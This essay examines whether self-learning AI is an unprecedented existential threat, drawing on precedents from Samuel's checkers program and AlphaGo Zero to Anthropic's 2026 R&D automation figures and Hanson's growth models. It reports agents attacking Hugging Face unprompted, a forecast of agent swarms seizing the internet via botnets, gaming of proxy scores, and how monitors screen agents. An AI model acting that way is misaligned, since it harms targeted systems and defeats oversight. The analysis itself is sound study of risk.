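# Is self-learning AI an unprecedented existential threat? What past experience can and cannot show

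## The claim that self-learning AI has no precedent

Self-learning AI gets its abilities from training on data or from its own trial and error, not from rules that people write. In a stronger sense, the term means AI that also helps build its successors. The chatbots and coding assistants of the 2020s are all self-learning in the ordinary sense, and some companies now say their systems have begun to help build their successors.

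Some researchers, and some of the people who run those companies, think that such systems could wipe out humanity or take away its control over its future. Some of them also claim that nothing in the past resembles this danger closely enough to show how it will turn out. Critics answer that people have called every new technology unique, and that past transitions, though imperfect comparisons, are the best evidence available. The disagreement affects when governments regulate AI. A government that trusts the record of earlier technologies can let AI develop and tighten the rules after each accident, while one that thinks the record is worthless has to act on an argument, before anything has gone badly wrong.

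### Learned and programmed systems

In a programmed system such as payroll software, somebody wrote the line of code that applies a higher tax rate above a certain income. If a payslip comes out wrong, an engineer can find that line, read it and correct it.

To make a learned system, engineers instead start with a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers (billions of them in today's chatbots), and set those numbers more or less at random. Then they give it an example, such as the first half of a sentence, and compare its output with the real second half. Backpropagation, a method for tracing the error back through the network, calculates whether to raise or lower each number to reduce the error, and the training program adjusts every number slightly. After enough repetitions on enough text, the network completes sentences well and has also learned to do things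 nobody specified, such as translate between languages.

Reinforcement learning replaces the worked examples with a score. The system tries actions, and training adjusts it towards those that earn more points. Engineers do not need to know how to do the task, as long as they can score the system's attempts. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, a program improves by playing against copies of itself. Companies now use reinforcement learning to train AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a computer terminal.

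The engineers end up with a file of numbers, and no line in it corresponds to a rule. When the system goes wrong, they cannot look up the cause as the payroll engineer can. They test it, gather more examples or change the score, and train it again. Researchers can trace only some of what happens inside a network.

### What counts as an existential threat

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the phrase "existential risk" its usual meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted dangers by how many people they affect (one person, a region or group, or everybody) and by whether the victims can recover, calling a danger "endurable" if they can and "terminal" if they cannot. A life sentence is terminal for one person, and a genocide is terminal for a people. An existential risk is terminal for everybody. Its outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and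 drastically curtail its potential".

Bostrom's definition excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons, and even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, because he thought humanity could eventually recover from either. It also excludes much of what people fear from AI, including fraud, mass unemployment and destructive cyberattacks. In arguments about AI, the term usually means something that could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its own future. A world in which thriving machines had replaced every human being would clearly count as a catastrophe under this usual definition, but might not under Bostrom's.

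The "threat" half of the phrase is much easier to satisfy. Bostrom counts an outcome as a risk whenever people cannot rule it out given what they know at the time, even if it later proves to have been physically impossible. So a person can call AI an existential threat and still think disaster unlikely. The term also does not imply malice. In Bostrom's example, somebody asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

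### The claim, step by step

The best-known public warning about AI is the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. It is a single sentence, with no supporting argument, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signing it did not require believing that AI has no precedent, since it groups AI with two dangers that already have a history.

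The stronger claim needs premises, which different people supplied over some seventy-five years. Put together, they run as follows.

1. The system's abilities come from training, and its makers cannot fully read how it produces them.
2. The system may speed up its own improvement.
3. It may come to exceed people in most fields, and to act on its own.
4. An existential failure leaves nobody to learn from it.
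5. So no earlier technology is a sufficient guide.

The worry that AI researchers might not understand what they build predates today's systems. Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (drafted in 2006, published in 2008) compared AI research with bridge building. Nobody can say in general whether an arbitrary structure will carry a 30-ton vehicle, so civil engineers choose a design they understand and add a safety margin. Similarly, no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program multiplies correctly, but chips multiply reliably because their designers use circuits they understand. Yudkowsky feared that researchers would instead create AI by gradually accumulating parts that work, much as species evolve, with "no deep understanding of how the combined system works". He thought that not knowing how to build a friendly AI need not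 kill anybody, provided that the builders knew they were ignorant, and that the danger came from mistakenly believing they knew how.

This description still fits how companies make large models, but it is weak evidence that AI is unprecedented. Doctors gave patients aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and farmers bred cattle for thousands of years without a theory of genes. If opacity is a new kind of problem in AI, it must be because of what the opaque systems can do.

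By 1951, Alan Turing thought it probable that machines, once they began to think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should then expect them to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012). The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, described how self-improvement could lead to this. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

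Good's definition implies that the machine could design a better successor, but it doesn't imply an intelligence explosion, because the successor might be only slightly better. Suppose the first round of AI-made improvement adds 10 units of ability and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The gains shrink toward zero, and their sum approaches 10 / (1 − 0.5), or 20 units. If each round instead adds a tenth more than the one before, the sum has no limit, and growth continues until something outside the loop stops it, such as a shortage of chips or electricity. Whether an explosion occurs therefore depends on the ratio between one round's gain and the next, and on how long each round takes. Good had no measurement of either. He also forecast that the machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century, and it was not. *The Coming Technological Singularity*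 (Vinge, 1993) reprints that forecast along with the passage.

Good also supported the project. He opened the article by asserting that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he called it the last invention that people would ever need, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. He expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which was a good guess. He declined to guess about the later machines, all of which earlier machines would design. Much of the later argument that self-learning AI has no precedent builds on the reason for that refusal, which is that experience with human designers may stop being relevant if the designers are no longer human.

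Yudkowsky compared humans with other animals to show what it might mean for people to share the world with something more capable than they are. Humans had no great advantage in claws, teeth or armour, and nothing about them in the distant past would have suggested that they would one day build tanks. Their intelligence made that possible. He then made the most direct statement of the claim in the older literature, that AI "does not belong in the same graph" as progress in medicine, manufacturing and energy, because "sufficiently tall skyscrapers don't potentially start doing their own engineering".

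Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, makes a similar point by asking how many cases people know of in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. His own example is a baby, whose cries can control its mother. The question is effective, but it relies on the historical record, because Hinton is asking listeners to count past cases and conclude that such control is rare. Anyone who relies on this count has accepted that the past bears on AI, and must then discuss which cases to count and how much a difference between species resembles a difference between people and software.

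Being able to overpower humanity also does not mean that an AI would do it. Yudkowsky gave the name "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake" to the mistake of inferring that an AI will do something because it can. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it does not follow that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. He applied this to frightening forecasts as well as hopeful ones. The argument "A sufficiently powerful AI could wipe out humanity, therefore we should not build it" does not explain why the AI would do so.

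The premise that there is no second try comes from Bostrom. Humanity learned to manage fires, epidemics, car crashes and industrial disasters because they happened many times and people survived them. In this reactive approach, as he called it, people see what happens, limit the damage and learn from it. He considered it unworkable when people could not recover from the first failure. He added that people may not fear such risks enough, because their instincts and institutions developed in response to dangers that humanity could survive.

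This is the hardest premise to dispute, but it applies only to the final failure. Smaller failures may come first, and people can study those. Bostrom conceded in a footnote that small meteors help astronomers estimate the chance of a species-killing one, but added that most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent. Whether AI has comparable smaller failures is partly a factual question, and in 2002, when he wrote, there were no AI agents whose failures people could study.

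Engineers also have some practice with work that has to be right the first time. Yudkowsky described how chip makers cannot patch 155 million transistors after a chip leaves the factory, so engineers and software construct a formal proof that the design is correct. Success can be possible without a second try, but it depends more on understanding the system beforehand, which is a serious problem when the system is an AI stored as an unreadable file of numbers.

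Together, the four premises establish only that there is no record of an AI-caused extinction. People have lived with each part of the threat before: opaque products, growth that fed on itself, encounters between more and less capable groups, and damage that nobody could undo. The combination is new, and that can matter. If a system that nobody can read also trains its successor, a flaw may pass down several generations before anyone notices it. But most events are new combinations of old things, and a defender who answers every comparison with another difference makes the claim impossible to refute. The defensible claim is that AI has no sufficient precedent, which means that earlier technologies may inform a forecast about AI but not settle it.

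### The claim in 2026

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026 it judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for this, though they were improving in relevant respects, such as working unaided. It also reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control is.

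Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave more urgent warnings as the year went on. In January, he expected AI to become "better than humans at essentially everything" before long and thought disaster plausible but not inevitable, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. By September, Amodei (2026) was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and that this process could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". His other reason for urgency was an incident in July in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that AI's self-improvement is not yet fully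 autonomous.

Amodei accepts most of the premises, in their 2026 form, but not the conclusion. He introduced the dangers with the words "like many technologies before it, AI brings risks". His main proposal is for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. He cited a precedent from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among the staff. He runs a company that sells these systems, so he has an incentive to believe that they can be safe in careful hands. Even so, his use of a banking precedent is notable because he expects so much from the technology.

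In November, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that AI development is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of ruin. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, and that the right choices could make the risks "very small". He proposed legal speed limits on self-improvement. As a first step, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it in research on making later models more capable.

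Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, found this absurdly little. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to about 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, published on 2 December, Häggström (2026) revised the second figure to 85 and repeated that the only sensible thing is to stop the car. The two men largely agree that there is a danger but disagree about how well developers can see it. Amodei, who in September called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", thinks developers can see well enough to steer if they slow down. Häggström thinks the driver has no idea where the edge is, so a lower speed only delays the fall. The safety record of other technologies would not settle this, because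 the two disagree about how well developers understand the AI they are building.

### Frequency and mechanism

A precedent is a past case similar enough to a new one that people can learn something from it about how the new one will go. They can do this in two ways.

One way to forecast an outcome is by frequency. A forecaster assigns the new case to a group of past cases, called a reference class, and calculates how often the outcome occurred in that group, which is the base rate. Insurers set premiums this way, without needing a theory of why a particular driver crashes. Forecasters often use a base rate as a prior, the probability they give an outcome before looking at evidence specific to the case.

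The other is by mechanism, the causal process behind an outcome. Someone who understands that process can forecast a result that has never occurred by working out what the causes will do under new conditions.

A family that has lived beside a river for thirty years without the water reaching their door might put the chance of a flood at zero, going only by their own memory. A hydrologist can measure the area that drains into the river, the slope of the land and the width of the channel, and calculate that a certain amount of rain in one day would put half a metre of water in their kitchen, even though this has never happened. The thirty dry years are also weak evidence that the house is safe. If such a flood has a 1 in 100 chance each year, the chance of seeing none in thirty years is 0.99 to the power of 30, or about 74 per cent.

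People routinely make the family's mistake. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) cites a 1962 study by Kates, who found people on flood plains to be "very much prisoners of their experience". The worst recent flood they remembered seemed to set the upper limit of the loss they thought worth preparing for. Other researchers found that people declined flood insurance even when heavy subsidies cut its price far below fair value.

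"It has never happened" is therefore a poor reason to dismiss an AI catastrophe. But the flood example offers only limited support for predictions of one, because hydrologists can forecast an unprecedented flood only by drawing on a good understanding of water. Yudkowsky pointed out that AI forecasters have neither actuarial statistics, like those for asteroid strikes, nor a precise and well-confirmed model, like those physicists use to rule out proposed disasters in their own field. He concluded that this makes an AI catastrophe more worrying. It does make estimates less reliable, but it widens the range of possible risk in both directions. A wide range that includes extinction is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that extinction is probable.

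The claim's premises are in tension here. If nobody can read how a learned system works, nobody can tell from its workings whether it will turn against people. Yudkowsky argued that observers might still foresee where a powerful AI will steer events without being able to follow its steps. He compared them to a passenger whose friend is driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, who can predict the arrival but none of the turns. But the passenger knows where his friend is trying to go, whereas the makers of a trained system cannot reliably read its goal. The forecast therefore has to rest on something more general, such as what almost any goal would require, or on behaviour that people have already observed.

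Amodei's most specific warning is of the latter sort. He assumed that later agents would behave as badly as those in the July incident but have greater abilities, and inferred that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He doesn't use a base rate. His conclusion depends on the misbehaviour persisting and the abilities growing as quickly as he expects, and developers can test both assumptions.

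### Six questions to ask of any precedent

Farming, the atomic bomb and the arrival of humans on a new continent resemble AI in different ways, and a case may offer many lessons about speed but none about control. Six questions help determine which lessons a given case can offer.

1. Does the thing act for itself? A bridge stays where its builders put it. An animal, a rival people or an AI agent has a next move of its own, and locks and fences that suffice for inert objects may not hold it.

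2. How fast does it spread? What counts is the speed relative to the response. A change that takes ten generations gives laws and habits time to form around it. Anyone with the hardware can copy software in minutes.

3. How broad are its effects? If a technology disrupts one trade, the rest of society can support the people in it. If it reaches most kinds of work and most institutions at once, less remains outside to do the supporting.

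4. Can people correct a failure? This is Bostrom's distinction between endurable and terminal harm. A long record of successful repairs says little about a failure that nobody can repair, unless smaller failures of the same kind come first.

5. Do people understand the mechanism? Where they do, even a single past case can support a forecast, and so can no case at all, as with the house by the river. Where they do not, they depend on counting, and the count is only as good as the choice of cases.

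6. Does survival bias the record? Survivorship bias is the distortion that arises because only those who lived through a danger are there to count how often people lived through it. Ask every inhabited village under a volcano whether an eruption ever wiped it out, and each will answer no. Humanity is in the position of such a village, since no human being could ever have observed human extinction. One partial remedy is to count cases from outside, among other species, and there the record is less comforting: by the estimate that Bostrom cites, 99 per cent of all the species that ever lived on Earth are extinct.

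## Programs that taught themselves, from checkers to AI research

Programs that learn for themselves date from the 1950s. They are the closest technical precedent for today's AI because they improve in much the same way. For decades the best known of them played board games. Game programs can't hurt anybody, but they allow a fair test of two of the premises: that makers may not understand what their system has learned, and that its skill may quickly surpass theirs. Whether AI can speed up its own improvement is a newer question, and the most direct evidence comes from AI companies in 2026.

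### A checkers program that beat its author

Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, worked on learning programs in his spare time for some years and published the results in the *IBM Journal* in July 1959. He chose checkers (draughts in Britain) because its rules were simple but there was no known procedure for winning. He estimated that a complete search of the game would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, which would take a computer 10²¹ centuries at three billion choices a second.

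The program instead looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it reached. It chose its move assuming that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the machine. The score was a count of the pieces plus a weighted sum, c₁x₁ + … + c₁₆x₁₆. Each x compared the two sides on some feature of the board, such as how freely their pieces could move, and each c set how much that feature mattered.

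Samuel first had the program memorise positions and their scores. With about 53,000 positions on tape, it played a very good opening, but its middle game hardly improved, and he rated it a better-than-average novice. He estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many positions to do much better, so he turned to a method that let it learn general lessons.

He wrote a list of 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time, but he did not know the right weights. The program found them by comparing its earlier ratings with later ones. If it rated a position at 10 and then, a move later and looking further ahead, rated its prospects at 14, the first rating was probably too low. The program then gave more weight to the features that had counted in its favour and less to those that had counted against it. When a feature repeatedly proved the poorest guide, the program moved it to the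 back of the reserve list and used another in its place.

The program also played against itself, as two players that Samuel called Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same ones for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights, so Alpha's next opponent was stronger. After Alpha lost a certain number of games, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case Alpha was stuck on a mediocre strategy.

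Samuel reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play checkers better than the person who wrote its program. In an early series of 28 games, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point. Two of them lost the top place and later regained it with the opposite sign, so the program now scored as a drawback what it had earlier scored as an advantage.

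People have overstated the abilities of self-learning programs for nearly as long as such programs have existed. Samuel's checkers program could beat him, but it had not mastered the game. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the program was a milestone in AI research but fell short of the claims made for it. Its fame left a false impression that checkers was solved, and researchers largely ignored the game for more than 25 years.

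### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener (1960), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found IBM's checkers machines alarming. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, he attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put into it. He thought people who believed this tended to assume they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

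He conceded that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they could build, but he worried that a machine might finish its task before anyone had worked out how it did it. Criticism would then come too late, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall before he can stop. He pointed out that a learning program could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, using tactics nobody had foreseen. The program was still clumsy in the endgame because it used the same strategy throughout. Even so, he concluded that such machines had escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers.

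He also worried about goals. He imagined a bottle factory that runs on instructions to maximise production. It fills up with unsaleable bottles, and its owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. His graver case was push-button war, in which he thought governments might well use learning machines to decide when to push the button. No machine could learn this from real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to train on war games, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. His argument contained the premise that there is no second try, some forty years before Bostrom, and gave a reason why the first try might fail.

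Samuel answered in *Science* that September, in a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints. Wiener had retold the *Arabian Nights* story of a genie, and Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie". He said that it has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. Any intentions it seems to have, he wrote, are the programmer's own, or lesser aims that follow from them by rules the programmer wrote. Samuel argued that anyone who thought otherwise must believe either in magic or that people are as mechanical as machines.

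He had good reason to take this view of his own program. He had chosen its features, its method of adjusting the weights and the object of the game. The program often listed its 12 leading features, so he could see what it was relying on, and he could restore an earlier version by hand if the learning went wrong. His view also left the blame with people, where he thought it belonged. In comments written two decades later, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

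But Wiener's argument does not depend on the machine having a will. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner asked. Samuel's 1959 paper contains an example of the same problem. He had to tell the program that having more pieces than the opponent was good. If he had reversed the sign of that term, he noted, the program would have played to lose its pieces, and learning would have made it better at losing them. Every intention in that program would have come from Samuel, as he insisted, but it would have done the opposite of what he wanted.

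By 1981, Samuel thought that events had vindicated him. He called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and thought Wiener had become almost paranoid about automation, when computers had done a great deal of good. He also expected computers to take over many tasks that Wiener had considered beyond them, and supposed that this would have frightened Wiener even more. Two decades without a disaster are some evidence for Samuel's view. But Wiener had said that the danger would grow as machines became more capable, and the computers of 1981 were not capable enough to test that prediction.

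### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

Samuel knew that a programmer could also build a learning machine without listing features in advance, by starting with a randomly connected neural network and training it by reward and punishment. He expected this approach to lead to general-purpose learning machines, but thought practical ones were a long way off. In October 2017 Google's AI company DeepMind announced a program that used such a network to master the board game Go.

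An earlier version, AlphaGo, had beaten the 18-time world champion Lee Sedol after training on thousands of games between people. AlphaGo Zero learned from no human games (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017). It saw only the stones on the board and began by playing at random. Its training repeated four steps.

1. The network takes a position, s, and produces two things: a probability for each possible move, p, and a forecast of the winner, v, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

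2. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search looks ahead from s. It mostly explores the moves that the network favours, uses the network's forecasts to judge the positions they lead to, and spends more effort on the lines that turn out well. The result is a second set of move probabilities, π, which is usually better than p because it takes account of what might happen next.

3. The program draws a move at random according to π and repeats the search for the other player, until both players pass and the game ends. The result, z, is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

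4. The training program samples positions from recent games and adjusts the network's numbers, θ, so that p moves towards π and v moves towards z. The adjusted network then guides the next games.

Training tries to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. *Learning to Play*, a survey of reinforcement learning in games, gives the formula (*Learning to Play* (2026) takes it from DeepMind's paper):

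l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first part penalises bad forecasts. If the network rated a win as likely (v = 0.6), the penalty is (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56, if it then lost and 0.16 if it won.

The second part penalises move probabilities that differ from the search result. To compute πᵀ log p, the program multiplies the search's probability for each move by the logarithm of the network's probability and adds up the results. Suppose there are only two legal moves, and the network gives each 50 per cent while the search gives them 90 and 10. The penalty is about 0.69, and it falls to about 0.33 once the network's probabilities match the search's.

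In the last part, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the network's adjustable numbers, and c is a constant that sets how much that sum counts. This part discourages overfitting, in which a network fits its examples so closely that it does poorly on new ones. The network learns from the first two parts. *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games* (2020) left out the third part in its experiments and used another standard safeguard against overfitting.

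The search is slow, but it improves on the network's rough judgement. The network is then trained to match the improved judgement, and the next search uses the updated network. Samuel had pursued nearly the same idea with Alpha. He wanted its score for the current position to match the score at the end of the moves it expected. DeepMind's program did not need his list of features, and it also learned directly from the result of each game.

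After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It had learned by playing millions of games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for sixty years would play about 219,000. After 40 days, it also outperformed Master, the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Silver and Hassabis reported that it had rediscovered much of what people had learned about Go over thousands of years and had also found unconventional strategies. They were describing their own company's product, but the 100 to 0 score depends little on their interpretation.

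*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (December 2017) described DeepMind's AlphaZero, which applied almost the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. The program overtook the chess program Stockfish after 4 hours of training and the shogi program Elmo after less than 2. After 8 hours of training in Go, it passed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. Samuel had accepted that his approach would require reprogramming for each new application. AlphaZero used one algorithm for all three games, although it had to learn each from scratch.

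### From the board to the world

AlphaGo Zero showed that a program can, within days and without human examples, go far beyond everything people have learned in a field. Anyone who expects AI to level off at about human ability because it learns from human writing needs a reason that would not also have applied to Go. Such reasons exist for many kinds of work, but they are weaker in mathematics and programming, where a computer can score an answer without human judgment by checking a proof or running a test.

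Go is also unusually easy to learn by trial and error. Its rules never change and can be built into the program exactly, so a simulated game is as good as a real one and takes few resources to run. Nobody can run a million trial versions of a vaccination campaign. Wiener had seen this difficulty with war, where practice would kill the people it was meant to benefit.

The score in Go is also perfect, because DeepMind wanted a program that won and z records whether it did. Most work has no such number, so engineers use a substitute, such as whether the code passes its tests or whether a person likes the answer. A system can sometimes score well on the substitute without doing the job, and a better learner is more likely to find out how. This is what Wiener meant by a victory on points. The long run of game-playing programs gives no reassurance about it, because those programs were scored on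 real victories.

AlphaGo Zero could only place a stone or pass. It could not copy itself, open an internet connection or change the way DeepMind counted wins. Its good behaviour is therefore almost no evidence of how a system that can do those things would behave, and an AI agent with a computer terminal potentially can. The first of the six questions is whether the thing acts for itself, and game programs do so only in a very narrow sense.

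AlphaGo Zero became a better player, but people designed its network, search and loss function, and it could not change any of them. It therefore did not improve itself in the way I. J. Good imagined, with machines designing better machines. The nearest thing to Good's process is AI that works on AI research.

### How much AI research AI now does

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype measure of this, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. The company reviewed internal records of its work, including Slack messages, and rated its AI research and development on a scale by Epoch AI, a research organisation. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general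 instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy the solution alone.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led less than 1 per cent of this work in February and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

This is Anthropic's assessment of itself, based on records that outsiders cannot see. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to let evaluators from several other organisations work inside it, with access comparable to its employees'. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the evaluators are also to monitor key metrics. They could then check figures like these.

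The scale can exaggerate a change. A task moves from AL3 to AL4 when a person stops directing the AI closely and starts supervising it. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude, or a little more trust from the staff, could have moved them all up to it. So although the share grew more than 26-fold, that does not mean Claude became 26 times more capable. Two readings six months apart are also weak evidence of what will happen in the next six months.

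More importantly, the index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes, and speed is what matters for an intelligence explosion. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that it considered its AI research significantly faster because of AI, but did not yet believe it was going twice as fast as it would without AI. This estimate is more relevant than the index but less certain, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have worked without AI.

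It may seem odd that AI takes part in over 90 per cent of the work without doubling its speed. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, accounts for this. If a fraction f of a job goes k times faster and the rest goes no faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If AI doubles the speed of 90 per cent of the work, the whole goes 1 / (0.1 + 0.45), or about 1.8, times as fast. If AI instead does 26 per cent of the work instantly and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole goes only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. These figures are illustrations, because a share of the work in Anthropic's index may not equal the same share of the time.

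Anthropic has run into this limit with its own code. The Next Web's headline is *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder's is *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Either way, people cannot review the code as fast as Claude writes it, so review has become the bottleneck.

The law also gives a reason not to treat the present speed as a limit. With 90 per cent of the work fully automated, the speed-up cannot exceed 10 times, however good the AI is, but with 99 per cent it can reach 100 times. The last few human steps slow the work most, so companies have the strongest incentive to automate them, including the step of checking what the AI has done.

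Even a large speed-up would not show that the process could sustain itself. That depends partly on how long each round in Good's argument takes. Suppose the first round takes 12 months, and every new model brings the same gain as the last and shortens the work on its successor by a tenth. The next rounds take 10.8 months, then about 9.7, and the total approaches 12 / (1 − 0.9), or 120 months. On paper, an unlimited number of generations would fit into ten years.

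In practice some step would stop shrinking. If every model needs a three-month training run, no round can take less than three months, however much AI speeds up the other steps, and progress ends up fast but steady. To find out which picture fits AI research better, researchers would have to see how its pace responds to each new model over several generations, after allowing for extra chips and staff, which would speed up a company's research anyway. Neither the share of tasks that Claude leads nor a judgement that AI has not yet doubled the pace can separate the effect of better models from that of more chips and staff.

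The Decoder summarises three futures outlined by Anthropic. The trend may stall, for example because of a shortage of chips or energy. AI may make research much more efficient while people still set its direction, so that a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. Or AI may come to develop its successors by itself. Anthropic places itself on the second path and considers a stall unlikely, since it sees no sign of the curves flattening. That is weak evidence, because growth that will level off can look exponential until it is about halfway to its limit. But the stalls in most earlier technologies are equally weak evidence that AI will stall.

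Wiener's worry about time applies to this work whichever future arrives. In August, around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month, or an average of over 370 a second. Software checks every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. That rate may be low because the agents seldom try anything they should not, or because the software misses it when they do, and Anthropic cannot tell which from the rate alone. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

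## The farming and industrial revolutions

If AI speeds up AI research, its progress will reinforce itself, as growth did in the farming and industrial revolutions. Farming could feed more people than hunting, and larger populations came up with more ideas about farming. A similar feedback loop ran much faster during industrialization. These are the two largest economic transitions on record, so they are the obvious precedents for how quickly a third might happen and how it might affect the people living through it.

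### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson tried to use this record to make a forecast. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes two million years of world output as a sequence of growth modes, three in his preferred model. In each mode, the economy doubles at a steady interval until a faster mode emerges within it and takes over.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with the previous mode |
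|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times as fast |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times as fast |

The forecast takes three steps.

1. Divide each doubling time by the next one. This gives 224,000 / 909, or about 246, for the change to farming, and 909 / 6.3, or about 144, for the change to industry.
2. Assume that the next mode will speed up growth by a similar factor.
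3. Divide the industrial doubling time by each factor. Since 6.3 years is about 329 weeks, the economy would come to double every 1.3 weeks (329 / 246) or every 2.3 weeks (329 / 144).

Even at the slower of those speeds, the economy would grow several million-fold in a year, and a parliament may take about that long to pass one law.

To estimate when this might start, Hanson assumed that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. Output doubled about 8.9 times under hunting and 7.6 times under farming. It has already doubled more than 9.2 times under industry, so by this rule the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting gave dates from 2067 to 2120. When Hanson refitted the model using only data up to 1900, the doubling time for industry was nearly the same, at 6.4 years, but the transition to industry moved from 2020 to about 2060. He concluded that the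 model was better at estimating growth speeds than dates.

He admitted that readers might find this too fantastic to take seriously, but answered that forecasts of the earlier transitions would have sounded just as fantastic. He has a point. Someone in 1700 who had today's estimates and applied the factor of 246 to the growth rate under farming would have predicted an economy that doubled every 3.7 years. World output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020). The prediction would have been about five times too fast, but expecting the farming rate to continue would have been wrong by a factor of nearly fifty.

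Hanson also proposed a cause in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an IEEE Spectrum article for general readers. He reasoned that an improvement confined to one small sector cannot speed up a whole economy much, but that labour is different because wages account for about two thirds of income in rich countries. If machines could do most mental work, companies could add workers by copying them, which takes far less time than raising and educating a child. This argument does not require AI to improve itself or be cleverer than people. However, the article's forecast does not match its own figures. A present doubling time of 15 years and a speed-up of 60 to 250 times give a new doubling time of between three weeks and three months, but the forecast is a week to a month.

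### Why two transitions are a weak basis

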